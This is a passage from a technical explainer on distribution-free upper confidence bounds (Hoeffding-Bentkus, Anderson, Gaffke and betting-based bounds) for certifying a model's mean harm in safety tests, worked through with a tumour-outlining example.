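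For very small counts, the factor e makes Bentkus's test need more observations than the relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound, which Hoeffding also proved. With no observed harm, Bentkus's test needs 78 observations at the 5% limit, and the Chernoff bound needs 59. The *Hoeffding-Bentkus bound* uses whichever of the two gives the smaller tail probability. This needs no correction because both limit the same probability, that of a sample mean this low or lower, so the smaller limit also holds. Including the Maurer-Pontil bound would require a correction because it also depends on the sample variance.

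The next table gives the fewest observations a candidate needs to pass at τ = 5% and δ = 0.05 for a given number of recorded harms.

| Harms observed | Hoeffding | Maurer-Pontil | Hoeffding-Bentkus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 174 | 59 |
| 1 | 639 | 248 | 113 |
| 4 | 751 | 361 | 211 |
| 12 | 1,023 | 599 | 428 |

Hoeffding-Bentkus does well here without measuring the variance. A variable between 0 and 1 with mean p has a variance of at most p(1 − p), so a low mean implies a low variance. The bound uses this fact, and it needs neither a union bound nor the term with 7/3. This suits safety tests, where the limit on the mean is usually small.

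Hoeffding-Bentkus does less well when the variance is far below p(1 − p). For the tumour-outlining model with an average of 4% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the variance is 0.0009 and p(1 − p) is 0.0384. It needs nearly 2,100 observations there, almost twice as many as Maurer-Pontil.

Bentkus also proved a version that uses the variance, with a constant of e²/2 (about 3.7). According to *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023), it is sharper than any bound derived from an exponential moment, provided that the variance or an upper limit on it is known. When neither is known, an *empirical Bentkus bound* combines Bentkus's bound with an upper bound on the variance through a union bound, as Maurer and Pontil did.

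### Use in risk-controlling prediction

The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound became common through work on models that return a set of possible answers. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that reads brain scans and lists plausible diagnoses. The loss from leaving the true diagnosis off the list is much higher for a stroke than for a healthy patient. Longer lists lower the expected loss but are less useful. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the expected loss for each list size and picks the shortest lists for which this bound, and the bound for all longer lists, is below the limit.

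This is a safety test repeated over many settings of one model. As with the thresholds in COIN, the repetition needs no correction. Here the reason is that the expected loss cannot increase as the lists grow.

Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on simulated losses between 0 and 1, with true means of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and samples of 100 to 10,000, repeating each case a million times. Hoeffding-Bentkus was among the best for yes-or-no losses. For graded losses, drawn from beta distributions, a betting bound that adapts to the variance beat all the others, including the empirical Bernstein bound. They therefore recommended the betting bound for graded losses and the exact binomial bound for yes-or-no losses. Hoeffding-Bentkus was not their first choice for either kind. They also judged that about 1,000 observations are enough to bring the bound within 10% of a true mean of 0.1, and about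 10,000 for a mean of 0.001.

Later the same year, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to harms that may rise and fall as the setting changes. For each setting, the method computes a p-value, here an upper bound on the probability of a sample mean as low as the one observed if the true harm exceeds the limit. A setting counts as safe if its p-value is small enough after a correction for the number of settings. For losses between 0 and 1, the paper's standard choice is the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value.

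In one experiment they used 4,000 images to tune a model that labels the objects in photographs, so that on average at most 20% of its labels would be wrong, with δ = 0.1. In another, a classifier could decline to answer, and the loss recorded only whether an answer was right or wrong. There they dropped the factor e and used the exact binomial probability. Hoeffding-Bentkus is still used, for example in *Performative Risk Control* (2025), for models whose predictions change the data they later receive.

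### What the bounds assume

All these bounds except the martingale versions require independent observations. The Maurer-Pontil and Hoeffding-Bentkus bounds also require a range known in advance, and Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities require the variance or an upper limit on it.

None of these bounds requires identical distributions. Like Hoeffding's bound, they apply to the average of the means when the means differ. Maurer and Pontil's proof covers this case because differences between the means increase the expected sample variance. If scans come from two hospitals, for instance, a gap between their harm rates adds to σ̂² and slightly widens the margin. Bates and colleagues do assume identical distributions because their guarantee concerns future cases, which must resemble the calibration data.

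### Sharper constants

An empirical Bernstein bound is called *sharp* if its margin approaches the one Bennett's formula would give with the true variance as the sample grows. Maurer and Pontil's bound is not sharp because it uses ln(2/δ) where Bennett's formula uses the smaller ln(1/δ), and this difference doesn't shrink with more data. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Wang and Ramdas, 2024) puts the excess width at 11% for δ = 0.05.

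Wang and Ramdas removed it by splitting the error unevenly. They give only δ/m to the variance and keep the rest for the mean, whereas Maurer and Pontil give δ/2 to each. The table shows margins from Wang and Ramdas's simulation with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each is given as a multiple of the margin with a known variance. The last column shows a bound from the betting family, by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, that needs no union bound.

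| Observations | Maurer-Pontil | Uneven split | Without union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.12 | 2.26 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 | 1.48 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The uneven split therefore helps only in large samples. In the running example, it raises the requirement from 174 to 222 observations with no harm and from about 600 to about 690 with 2% harm. The stricter error level for the variance enlarges the term that falls with 1/m, and at these sample sizes that term matters more than the 11%.

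*Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2025) derives tighter bounds on the variance itself, and uncertainty about the variance contributes most of the 7/3. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives explicit bounds that hold simultaneously at all sample sizes after a short starting period, often fewer than 100 observations. The 2026 paper on operators improves bounds for matrices whose variance is concentrated in a few directions, which does not help with a single harm measure.

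Even a sharp empirical Bernstein bound loses some precision because it applies Markov's inequality to an exponential. At δ = 0.05, it still needs about 2.2 times as much data as the normal approximation in large samples. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) closes this gap with a betting method whose guaranteed interval approaches the width of the normal approximation's interval when the data are independent and identically distributed.

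## Can a guaranteed bound use the whole sample?

For graded harm, the bounds covered so far use only the sample's mean, or its mean and variance. These leave out details such as whether the harm is spread evenly over the cases or concentrated in a few severe ones. In 1969 the statistician Theodore Anderson published a guaranteed bound that uses every observed value. It only slightly reduces the data a typical safety test needs, but a successor from 2005 reduces it a great deal. A proof that the successor is valid appeared in July 2026.

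### Anderson's band

The *distribution function* F(x) is the probability that the harm measure Z is at most x. Its counterpart in the data is the *empirical distribution function*, the share of observations at or below x. Suppose the observations are independent, come from one distribution and lie between 0 and 1. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function is nowhere more than

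β = sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

below the empirical one. This constant, due to Pascal Massart (1990), requires δ to be at most 0.5. It is the same number as Hoeffding's margin.

Anderson's bound is the largest mean that a distribution inside this band can have. A low distribution function means little probability on small values, so the largest mean belongs to the lower edge of the band. To construct that distribution, take a share β of the probability away from the smallest observations and put it at 1, the top of the range. The mean then rises to

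sample mean + β · (1 − average of the removed values).

The removed values cannot be negative, so the bound is never above Hoeffding's when δ is at most 0.5. Learned-Miller and Thomas proved this in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) by writing the bound as a sum over the gaps between sorted observations. For identically distributed data, their algebra also gives a slightly improved Hoeffding bound that uses the smallest observation in place of the lower end of the range.

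They state that Anderson's bound is strictly lower than Hoeffding's, but the two are equal when all the removed values are zero, as is normal in a safety test for rare harm. A candidate with no recorded harm needs 600 observations to pass the 5% limit with either bound. Anderson used the exact constant for each sample size, which is slightly smaller than β but reduces the 600 observations needed by only about seven.

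When harm is graded, Anderson's bound still needs only slightly less data than Hoeffding's. The values it removes are the smallest in the sample, so their average is at most the sample mean, which must be below 5% for the candidate to pass. The bound can therefore reduce the data needed by at most about 10%. Suppose the tumour-outlining model, which misses 4% of the tumour area on average, misses 1% on half the tumours and 7% on the other half. It passes with 14,682 observations under Anderson's bound, about 2% fewer than under Hoeffding's.

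According to *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021), Anderson's bound tends to be much tighter than Maurer and Pontil's unless the variance is tiny compared with the range and the sample is large enough. Mild graded harm with a strict limit is such an exception, and the outlining model needs far less data with Maurer and Pontil's bound. Other researchers have proposed bands of different shapes, which give a lower bound for some samples and a higher one for others.

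### Random heights in place of a fixed band

Anderson's bound can also be described through the heights of the true distribution function at the observed values. Sort the observations as z_1 ≤ … ≤ z_m and set z_(m+1) = 1. If the true function has heights u_1 to u_m at these points, its mean is at most

M(z, u) = 1 − Σ u_i · (z_(i+1) − z_i).

Learned-Miller and Thomas call this the *induced mean*. The true heights are unknown, but for a continuous distribution they behave like m random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then sorted. Anderson's method uses one fixed set of heights, low enough that, with probability 1 − δ, every true height is at or above its fixed counterpart. The bound is wide because the fixed heights allow for all the true heights being low at once.

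Phan and colleagues draw the heights at random instead. They first choose a rule T that ranks all possible samples from harmless-looking to harmful-looking, for example by sample mean. For each random draw of heights, they find the largest induced mean among all samples ranked at or below the observed one. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these maxima.

The proof of coverage works for any ranking. Suppose the bound for a sample x falls below the true mean μ. Random heights then produce a maximum of μ or more with probability at most δ. Every sample ranked at or below x has an induced mean of at least μ when combined with its own true heights, and those heights are distributed like the random ones. Samples ranked at or below x therefore have a total probability of at most δ. The bound can fail only for samples in this lowest-ranked part, so it fails with probability at most δ.

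If T ranks samples by Anderson's bound, the new bound is never above Anderson's. The improvement comes from using the lower end of the range, which Anderson's method ignores. When a sample contains no harm, the ranking leaves no other sample to consider, and the bound becomes 1 − δ^(1/m), the same as Clopper-Pearson's. The candidate then passes with 59 observations instead of almost 600.

Phan and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples at each sample size from three distributions on the range from 0 to 1: one with mostly low values, one uniform and one with mostly high values. With δ = 0.05, the version that ranks by Anderson's bound was on average tighter than the Hoeffding and Maurer-Pontil bounds in all three cases. Its advantage over Anderson's bound was clear for mostly low values, the case closest to a safety test, and almost disappeared for mostly high ones. Ranking by the sum of squares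 made the bounds substantially tighter again. The main drawback is computation time, because each of about 10,000 random draws requires solving an optimisation problem. The whole calculation takes a few seconds for 50 observations.

### Gaffke's bound

In 2005 the statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed a test that leads to a simpler and tighter bound. For harm between 0 and 1, the computation has three steps:

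1. Add one observation with the value 1 to the sample.
2. Average the m + 1 values with random weights from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which all sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1 are equally likely.
3. Repeat the second step many times and take the 1 − δ quantile of the averages.

An easy way to draw the weights is to cut the interval from 0 to 1 at m random points and use the lengths of the m + 1 pieces. The candidate passes the safety test if the random average has a probability of at most δ of being τ or more, so the test does not need to compute the quantile.

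For example, suppose a model misses 0%, 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the tumour on five scans. With the added observation, the values are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. If the five random cuts fall at 0.12, 0.35, 0.41, 0.70 and 0.88, the weights are 0.12, 0.23, 0.06, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.12, and the weighted average is 0.238. Over many draws, 95% of the averages are at or below 0.521, which is Gaffke's bound at δ = 0.05. Anderson's bound for the same scans is 0.653 and Hoeffding's is 0.667. The sample mean is 0.12, so all three margins are wide, as expected with five observations.

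No simulation is necessary here, because whenever the bound is at least as high as the largest observation it has a closed form:

upper bound = 1 − (δ · Π(1 − Z_i))^(1/m).

If no observation exceeds the limit τ, the candidate therefore passes when (1 − τ)^m / Π(1 − Z_i) is at most δ. When there is no harm, this becomes the exact binomial test's condition, 0.95^m ≤ 0.05, and 59 observations are enough. If the model misses exactly 4% of every tumour, it takes 287 observations to pass.

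For yes-or-no data, Gaffke's bound equals Clopper-Pearson's at every count of harms. After the extra 1 is added, a sample with k harms has k + 1 values of 1 and the rest are 0, so the random average is the sum of k + 1 weights. Because the weights are gaps between random cuts, this sum has the same distribution as the position of the (k + 1)th smallest cut. The 1 − δ quantile of that distribution is the Clopper-Pearson bound.

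The random average in Gaffke's method is the induced mean of the observed sample with random heights. Phan and colleagues take the maximum over other samples as well, so their bounds are never below Gaffke's. Gaffke's bound is therefore never above Anderson's, or above Hoeffding's for δ up to 0.5.

The table shows how many observations a candidate needs in order to pass at τ = 5% and δ = 0.05 for three kinds of sample. In the second, one case has a harm of 0.5 and the rest have none. The third comes from the outlining model, with misses of 1% and 7%.

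| Bound | No harm | One harm of 0.5 | Half 1%, half 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 600 | 619 | 14,980 |
| Anderson | 600 | 619 | 14,682 |
| Maurer-Pontil | 174 | 211 | 1,138 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 59 | 91 | about 2,100 |
| Gaffke | 59 | 72 | 302 |

Gaffke's bound does at least as well as the better of Maurer-Pontil and Hoeffding-Bentkus in every column, so the tester doesn't have to choose between them before seeing the data.

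### Twenty-one years without a proof

Gaffke conjectured that the test was valid but did not prove it. A proof is difficult because the bound replaces the sample's own heights with fresh random ones. With its own heights, every sample has an induced mean of at least μ. But a misleadingly harmless sample has unusually low values, so its heights are also unusually low. Fresh heights will usually be higher and give a smaller induced mean. The substitution is therefore most dangerous for the samples that could cause a false pass.

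Learned-Miller and Philip Thomas independently found the same bound in 2019 and later added a reference to Gaffke's paper. Thomas had also worked on Seldonian algorithms. They suggested that, if the conjecture held, this would be the first practical confidence interval for many applications with samples of fewer than 30. They proved the conjecture for yes-or-no data and for two-valued distributions where one value is the top of the range. The second case reduces to Clopper-Pearson after rescaling. For other distributions they had only simulations, with 10,000 samples per setting, and the results were consistent with the conjecture. Two years later, Phan and colleagues still listed the bound among those without a proof of coverage, so an algorithm that used it could not yet count as Seldonian.

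Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, settled the question in eight pages. Their theorem concerns independent non-negative variables X_1 to X_m, each with a mean of at most 1. Let D_0 to D_m be uniform Dirichlet weights, and let K be the probability, over the weights alone, that Σ X_i · D_i is at most 1. Then for every α between 0 and 1

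Pr(K ≤ α) ≤ α.

K is therefore a valid p-value for the hypothesis that all the means are at most 1.

To apply the theorem to a safety test, set X_i = (1 − Z_i)/(1 − τ). These variables are non-negative because harm cannot exceed 1. If the candidate's true mean harm is τ or more, each has a mean of at most 1. The weights sum to 1, so the condition Σ X_i · D_i ≤ 1 is equivalent to

D_0 + Σ Z_i · D_i ≥ τ.

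The left side is Gaffke's random average, with D_0 as the weight of the added observation. K is the probability that this average reaches the limit, and the test passes the candidate when K is at most δ. The theorem guarantees that the probability of a false pass is at most δ.

With a single observation, K is 1/X when X is above 1, and the theorem is Markov's inequality. For larger samples, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, describe a simplification. Any distribution on the non-negative numbers with mean 1 is a mixture of distributions with the same mean and at most two possible values. Because K never increases when an observation increases, the claim only needs to be checked for these two-valued distributions. The distributions may differ from one observation to the next, a case the earlier proof for yes-or-no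 data does not cover.

### The width in large samples

Ming and colleagues also proved that the upper bound approaches

sample mean + z · σ̂ / √m

as the sample grows, where z is the 1 − δ quantile of the normal distribution, or 1.645 at δ = 0.05. This holds for independent, identically distributed data with some variance. The random weights are exponential variables divided by their sum, so by the central limit theorem their weighted average is nearly normal in a large sample. The added observation shifts the average by only about 1/m, which becomes negligible next to a margin of order 1/√m. In the limit, the guarantee then costs no extra data compared with the normal approximation.

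Safety tests are often far from that limit. For the outlining model with misses of 1% and 7%, the normal approximation would need 25 observations, while Gaffke's bound needs 302. Much of this difference is unavoidable for any bound with a guarantee. Suppose a second model behaves the same way except that it misses an entire tumour in 1.05% of cases. Its mean harm is just over 5%, so a guaranteed test must reject it at least 95% of the time. But 77% of samples of 25 scans would contain no complete miss, and a test can't tell the two models apart from those samples.

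This comparison gives a minimum sample size for any guaranteed test. If a test passes the first model nine times out of ten, it passes the second at least 0.9 · 0.9895^m of the time, where m is the number of observations. The guarantee allows at most 5%, so the test needs at least 274 observations. Gaffke's bound needs about 380 to pass the first model as often, so a better guaranteed bound could save at most about 28% of the data in this case.

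Ming and colleagues compared two-sided 95% intervals on simulated data. Gaffke's interval was shorter than those from several betting methods on all five distributions they tried, although they averaged over only five repetitions. In a larger experiment, with 250 or 1,000 repetitions per setting, they compared it with Morgane Austern and Lester Mackey's empirical Berry-Esseen interval, which is also guaranteed and has the same width in the limit. The Berry-Esseen interval was 1.18 to 4.40 times as wide as Gaffke's, with the largest ratio for data of very low variance. Ming and colleagues computed the Berry-Esseen interval on a coarse grid, which somewhat exaggerates the difference. *Exact, narrow and fast* also found that Gaffke's interval was the shortest of the guaranteed ones in samples of up to 30.

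Some of the permitted error still goes unused. In simulations with seven continuous distributions, 30 observations and a true mean exactly at the tested value, Gaffke's test wrongly rejected that value about 1.6% to 2.8% of the time, when 5% was permitted. The symmetric-polynomial test, which tolerates some dependence, did so less than 1% of the time. Ming and colleagues proved that this test's p-value is never smaller than Gaffke's. Gaffke already knew that the same is true of a betting test with the best stake chosen in hindsight.

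### Is there a better bound?

Gaffke's bound is *inadmissible*, which means that another valid procedure is never worse and sometimes better. Ming and colleagues constructed such a procedure. For two observations with X_1 = 0.5 and X_2 = 2, it lowers the p-value from 0.667 to 0.618, and the reduction is at most 0.052 for any pair. For three or more observations, it changes the p-value only if all but one or two of the X_i equal exactly 1. In a safety test, this would require nearly every observation to record a harm of exactly 5%, so the procedure does not yet reduce the amount of data needed in practice.

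Randomizing the test can produce a larger gain. When no observation exceeds the limit, the tester can multiply the p-value by a random number between 0 and 1, and the test remains valid. However, a candidate would then have about a 5.3% chance of passing a 5% limit after a single harmless observation. Few users would want to release a model because of a random draw.

Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026), in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, showed that any improvement has to rank samples differently. Among all guaranteed bounds that put samples in the same order of apparent harm as Gaffke's, none is ever lower. Their paper treats lower bounds for non-negative data, and the argument carries over to harm between 0 and 1 as follows. Let B be Gaffke's bound for some sample. There is a value c for which a sample of m observations all equal to c has the same bound, so

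B = 1 − (1 − c) · δ^(1/m).

A distribution that gives c with probability slightly above δ^(1/m), and 1 otherwise, has a mean just below B. With probability slightly above δ, every value in a sample from it is c. A bound noticeably lower than B for such samples would be below the true mean, so it would fail more often than δ permits. This is consistent with inadmissibility, because the improved procedure of Ming and colleagues changes the order of the samples.

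### Computing the bound

The simplest method is to simulate the weights. Learned-Miller and Thomas found that 10,000 draws give a reasonable approximation at δ = 0.05, but the simulation error can break the guarantee. The tester can use more draws to reduce this error or add an allowance for it. Smaller values of δ also require more draws.

The bound can also be computed without simulation. The density of the random average is a *B-spline*, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that join at the observed values. Ming and colleagues integrate this curve and search for the point where the integral reaches the required probability. They advise against using the direct formula for the distribution function when observations are equal or nearly equal, because large terms almost cancel, leaving mostly rounding error.

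*Exact, narrow and fast* (November 2026) gives a quicker algorithm for harm measures with a fixed set of possible values, such as a severity score from 0 to 4. It computes the tail probability as a Fourier integral and takes less than a millisecond, whatever the sample size. The speed matters because a Seldonian algorithm may predict the test's result for thousands of candidates during its search. The numerical error has no proven limit, but in 40,000 random problems the result was accurate to 12 decimal places relative to the range. The Python and R packages, both named gaffke, return a two-sided interval, so a safety test with δ = 0.05 needs the upper end of a 90% interval.

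### Independence, a known upper limit and a common mean

The theorem requires independent observations. Many betting methods need only a weaker condition, that each observation has the right mean given the earlier ones, as *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) points out.

The harm must also have an upper limit b that is known in advance, because the added observation takes that value. The upper bound does not depend on the lower end of the range. An unnecessarily high b increases the required sample size less with Gaffke's bound than with Hoeffding's. If b is 2 instead of 1 and the sample shows no harm, the number of observations needed at a limit of 0.05 rises from 59 to 119 with Gaffke's bound and from 600 to 2,397 with Hoeffding's.

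The third condition is that all observations have the same expected harm, though they may come from different distributions. Hoeffding's bound does not require this. Bissias and Learned-Miller point out that with unequal means, Gaffke's lower bound is guaranteed only for the largest mean. By symmetry, the upper bound is guaranteed only for the smallest. Suppose a tester takes half of the scans from a hospital where the model misses 1% of the tumour area on average and half from one where it misses 7%. The theorem then guarantees that the upper bound is at least 1% with probability 1 − δ, but does not guarantee this for the overall average of 4%.

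For yes-or-no harm, where the bound is Clopper-Pearson's, unequal means have no practical effect on a safety test, but the theorem does not establish this for graded harm. A tester can restore the common mean by drawing every scan at random from the combined records of both hospitals. If the halves are already fixed, the tester can instead pair each scan from one hospital with a scan from the other and treat each pair's average as one observation. Every pair then has the same expected harm, 4%, but the number of observations is halved. A candidate with no recorded harm would need 59 pairs, or 118 scans, to pass the 5% limit, still far fewer than the 600 that Hoeffding's bound requires.

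## How do bounds built from betting work?

Bounds built from betting take the safety data one record at a time and treat each record as a round in a game of chance. Unlike Gaffke's bound, they do not require the records to be independent.

### Betting against one value of the mean

Pick a value θ that the true mean harm might have, such as the limit τ. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets in every round that the next observation will show less harm than θ. For harm between 0 and 1, the wealth after m rounds is

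W = Π (1 + λ_i · (θ − Z_i)), multiplied over i from 1 to m.

The number λ_i is the stake. The gambler has to choose it before seeing Z_i but may use all earlier observations. The worst outcome is a complete harm, Z_i = 1, so the wealth can't become negative as long as λ_i lies between 0 and 1/(1 − θ). At the maximum stake, one complete harm reduces the wealth to zero.

If the true mean is θ, the expected value of θ − Z_i is zero and the game is fair. If the true mean is above θ, the gambler loses on average. The gambler can expect a profit only if the true mean is below θ, so the test rejects θ when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at δ = 0.05. The upper confidence bound is the largest θ that the test does not reject. A safety test needs only one game, at θ = τ, and the candidate passes if the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ.

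The table shows how the wealth changes in each of three games played on the same five scans as before, where a model misses 0%, 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the tumour.

| Scan | Harm | θ = 0.50, maximum stake | θ = 0.55, maximum stake | θ = 0.55, half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.94 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 7.20 | 9.88 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 11.52 | 17.56 | 5.41 |
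| 5 | 0.3 | 16.13 | 27.31 | 6.91 |

At the maximum stake, the gambler's wealth passes 20 in the bet against 0.55 but not in the bet against 0.50. The exact bound is 0.521, which is also Gaffke's bound for these five scans. According to *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data*, the two methods agree whenever no observation exceeds the tested mean and the gambler uses the best stake. At half the stake, the same scans don't rule out 0.55. The choice of stakes affects how much data the test needs but not its guarantee.

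### Markov's and Ville's inequalities

When the true mean is θ or more, the gambler's expected wealth is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the wealth then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. A candidate that exceeds the limit therefore passes with probability at most δ. The final wealth is an *e-value*, a non-negative statistic whose expectation is at most 1 under the tested hypothesis.

Jean Ville proved a stronger result in 1939, known as Ville's inequality. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is also at most δ, however long the game lasts. To prove this, suppose the gambler stops betting once the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is permitted because all later stakes can be set to zero. The final wealth under this strategy is at least 1/δ exactly when the original wealth reaches 1/δ at some point, and Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this by δ.

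### Hoeffding's bound as a poor bet

Hoeffding's bound can also be derived from a betting game. By Hoeffding's lemma, exp(s(θ − Z) − s²/8) has an expectation of at most 1 when the true mean is θ, so the wealth can be multiplied by this factor in each round. With s = sqrt(8 · ln(1/δ) / m) in every round, the wealth is at least 1/δ after m rounds exactly when θ is at or above Hoeffding's bound.

This game is usually unfair to the gambler, because the expected factor is below 1 unless the data have the largest possible variance. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) shows how to replace it with a fair one. The Hoeffding factor is a convex function of Z, so it lies on or below the straight line joining its values at Z = 0 and Z = 1. The factor of a fair bet with the same slope lies on or above that line, so the gambler does at least as well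 with the fair bet, whatever the data. At δ = 0.05, the required stake is certain to be within the permitted range once m reaches about 120.

Hoeffding's test needs 600 harmless scans in the running example because each scan multiplies the wealth by only 1.005. The fair bet with the same slope multiplies it by 1.0091, so the wealth reaches 20 after 331 scans. That bet stakes 17% of the maximum. At the maximum stake, the factor is 1/0.95, or 1.053, and 59 scans are enough, the same number as in the exact binomial test. No choice of stakes can pass a candidate sooner, because no observation can multiply the wealth by more than 1/0.95.

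### How much to stake

A high stake pays off on a harmless sample but ruins the gambler when a severe harm occurs. The table shows how many observations a candidate needs to pass at τ = 5% and δ = 0.05 if the gambler bets the same amount in each round. The last column is for the tumour-outlining model.

| Stake | No harm | One complete harm | Half 1%, half 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum | 116 | 144 | 586 |
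| Three-quarters | 78 | 115 | 396 |
| Maximum | 59 | never passes | 302 |
| Hoeffding's bound | 600 | 639 | 14,980 |

For a sample with one complete harm, the best constant stake is 82% of the maximum. With that stake, the betting bound needs 113 observations, the same number as the relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound.

A gambler who doesn't know which stake will suit the data can divide the initial wealth among several, because a combination of fair bets is still fair. Suppose half the money goes into an account that bets the maximum stake and half into one that bets half that stake. If the sample contains no harm, the candidate passes after 69 observations, compared with 59 when all the money is bet at the maximum stake. If a complete harm occurs early, the second account still has money, and the candidate can pass after 170 observations.

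Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let the stake depend on the variance. For small stakes, the logarithm of the wealth is close to λS − λ²V/2, where S is the sum of the differences θ − Z_i and V is the sum of their squares. The best constant stake is S/V, which gives S²/(2V). In the borderline case this just equals ln(1/δ), and the stake is then sqrt(2 · ln(1/δ) / V). Since V is roughly m times the variance, they use

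λ_i = sqrt(2 · ln(1/δ) / (m · v_i)),

where v_i is an estimate of the variance from the observations before round i. The estimate starts at 1/4, the largest possible value, so the gambler bets cautiously at first and raises the stakes if the harm turns out to vary little. They also cap the stake at a half or three-quarters of the maximum. (Their published formula has ln(2/δ) because it describes a two-sided interval, for which the gambler splits the money between a game for each end.)

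Unlike the Maurer-Pontil bound, this method needs no separate bound on the variance. The test remains valid even if a poor estimate of the variance leads to poor stakes. In their simulations, the betting interval was narrower than those of Hoeffding, Anderson, Bentkus, and Maurer and Pontil for all four types of distribution tested. However, the widths are averages over only five samples, and they gave Bentkus's method 1/4 as its upper limit on the variance, which disadvantages it for low-variance data. The interval of Phan and colleagues was very narrow for low-variance graded data but did poorly for fair coin flips at sample sizes near 200. It also took more than 11 minutes to compute for 300 observations, compared with less than half a second for the betting interval.

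### Aiming at a fixed sample size

The gambler in a safety test succeeds only if their wealth reaches 1/δ by the last round. Any wealth beyond 1/δ is useless, as is any money left over if they fall short. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) chooses the stakes to suit this goal.

A small coin game illustrates their idea. A gambler has two tosses of a fair coin to turn 1 into 4/3. A bet of 1/3 on heads reaches the target if the first toss is heads, and the gambler then stops. After tails, 2/3 remains, and betting all of it reaches 4/3 if the second toss is heads. The gambler succeeds three times out of four, which is the most that Markov's inequality allows. (The printed example has a target of √2, which nobody can reach with that probability.)

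The gambler should therefore look at the rounds left and the factor by which the wealth still has to grow. Let w = δW be the current wealth as a share of the target, and let R be the number of rounds left, including the present one. The STaR-Bets stake is

λ_i = sqrt(2 · ln(1/w) / (R · v_i)),

up to the permitted maximum, and betting stops when w reaches 1. Here v_i estimates the average squared distance from θ. A gambler who has fallen behind raises the stakes, and towards the end may risk everything. If a strategy always finishes with either nothing or exactly 1/δ, the test uses the whole permitted error: when the true mean is θ, the expected final wealth is 1, so the gambler must reach 1/δ with probability exactly δ.

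The same recalculation improves older bounds. Voráček and Orabona proved that a version of Hoeffding's test with recalculated stakes rejects every θ that the original rejects, and sometimes more. Recalculating doesn't help on a sample without harm, because every round goes as planned, so the test still needs 600 observations.

In simulations of graded and yes-or-no data, with 1,000 repetitions per setting, the new intervals were clearly narrower than those of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. For 30 yes-or-no observations, they were arguably better than Clopper-Pearson, the best deterministic interval for a count. This is possible because the implementation ends with a random draw and its result depends on the order of the data as well as the count.

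The proven results are weaker than the simulated ones. Voráček and Orabona's theorem covers the version without recalculation and gives a large-sample margin close to σ · sqrt(2 · ln(1/δ) / m), the leading term of Bernstein's inequality. This margin is wider than the normal approximation's by about as much as that of a sharp empirical Bernstein bound. They left open how much recalculation narrows it.

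### Reaching the width of the normal interval

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas explained the remaining gap in 2026 and closed it. For normal data with a known variance, the most powerful test at a planned sample size uses only the final sum and rejects θ if that sum exceeds a cutoff. STaR-Bets corresponds to a different test, which rejects θ as soon as the running total reaches a moving barrier. This test uses part of the permitted error on samples whose totals reach the barrier early but end below the cutoff.

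Their method, *GE-betting* (for Gaussian-efficient), starts from the best test and works backwards to the stakes. After each observation in the normal case, one can calculate the probability, assuming the mean is θ, that the final sum will clear the cutoff. This probability starts at δ and ends at 0 or 1. Its expected next value always equals its present value, which is also true of wealth in a fair game. Divided by δ, it is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and ends with either nothing or 1/δ. The stake that makes the wealth follow this path is

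λ_i = φ(Φ⁻¹(w)) / (w · sqrt(R · v_i)),

again up to the permitted maximum. Φ⁻¹(w) is the w quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density.

GE-betting stakes less than STaR-Bets. At δ = 0.05 and with the same variance estimate, the first stake is 2.06/sqrt(R · v_i) in GE-betting and 2.45/sqrt(R · v_i) in STaR-Bets. When the wealth is half the target, the numerators are 0.80 in GE-betting and 1.18 in STaR-Bets.

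The guarantee holds even though real harm measures are not normal. The normal case is used only to choose the stakes, and the game stays fair because the gambler fixes each stake before the observation and keeps it within the permitted range. For independent, identically distributed data with nonzero variance, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas proved that the width approaches that of the normal interval. This happens because each observation moves Φ⁻¹(w) by an amount that, to a first approximation, does not depend on the current wealth, so the result depends on the ordinary sample mean, as in the normal test. Under the earlier strategies, an observation's weight depends on the gambler's wealth when it arrives.

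The advantage appears only in samples large enough for the normal approximation to be good. In the running example, GE-betting needs a little over 60 harmless observations, compared with 59 for the exact test, because its variance estimate also starts at 1/4, which keeps the first few stakes low.

### Comparison with Gaffke's bound

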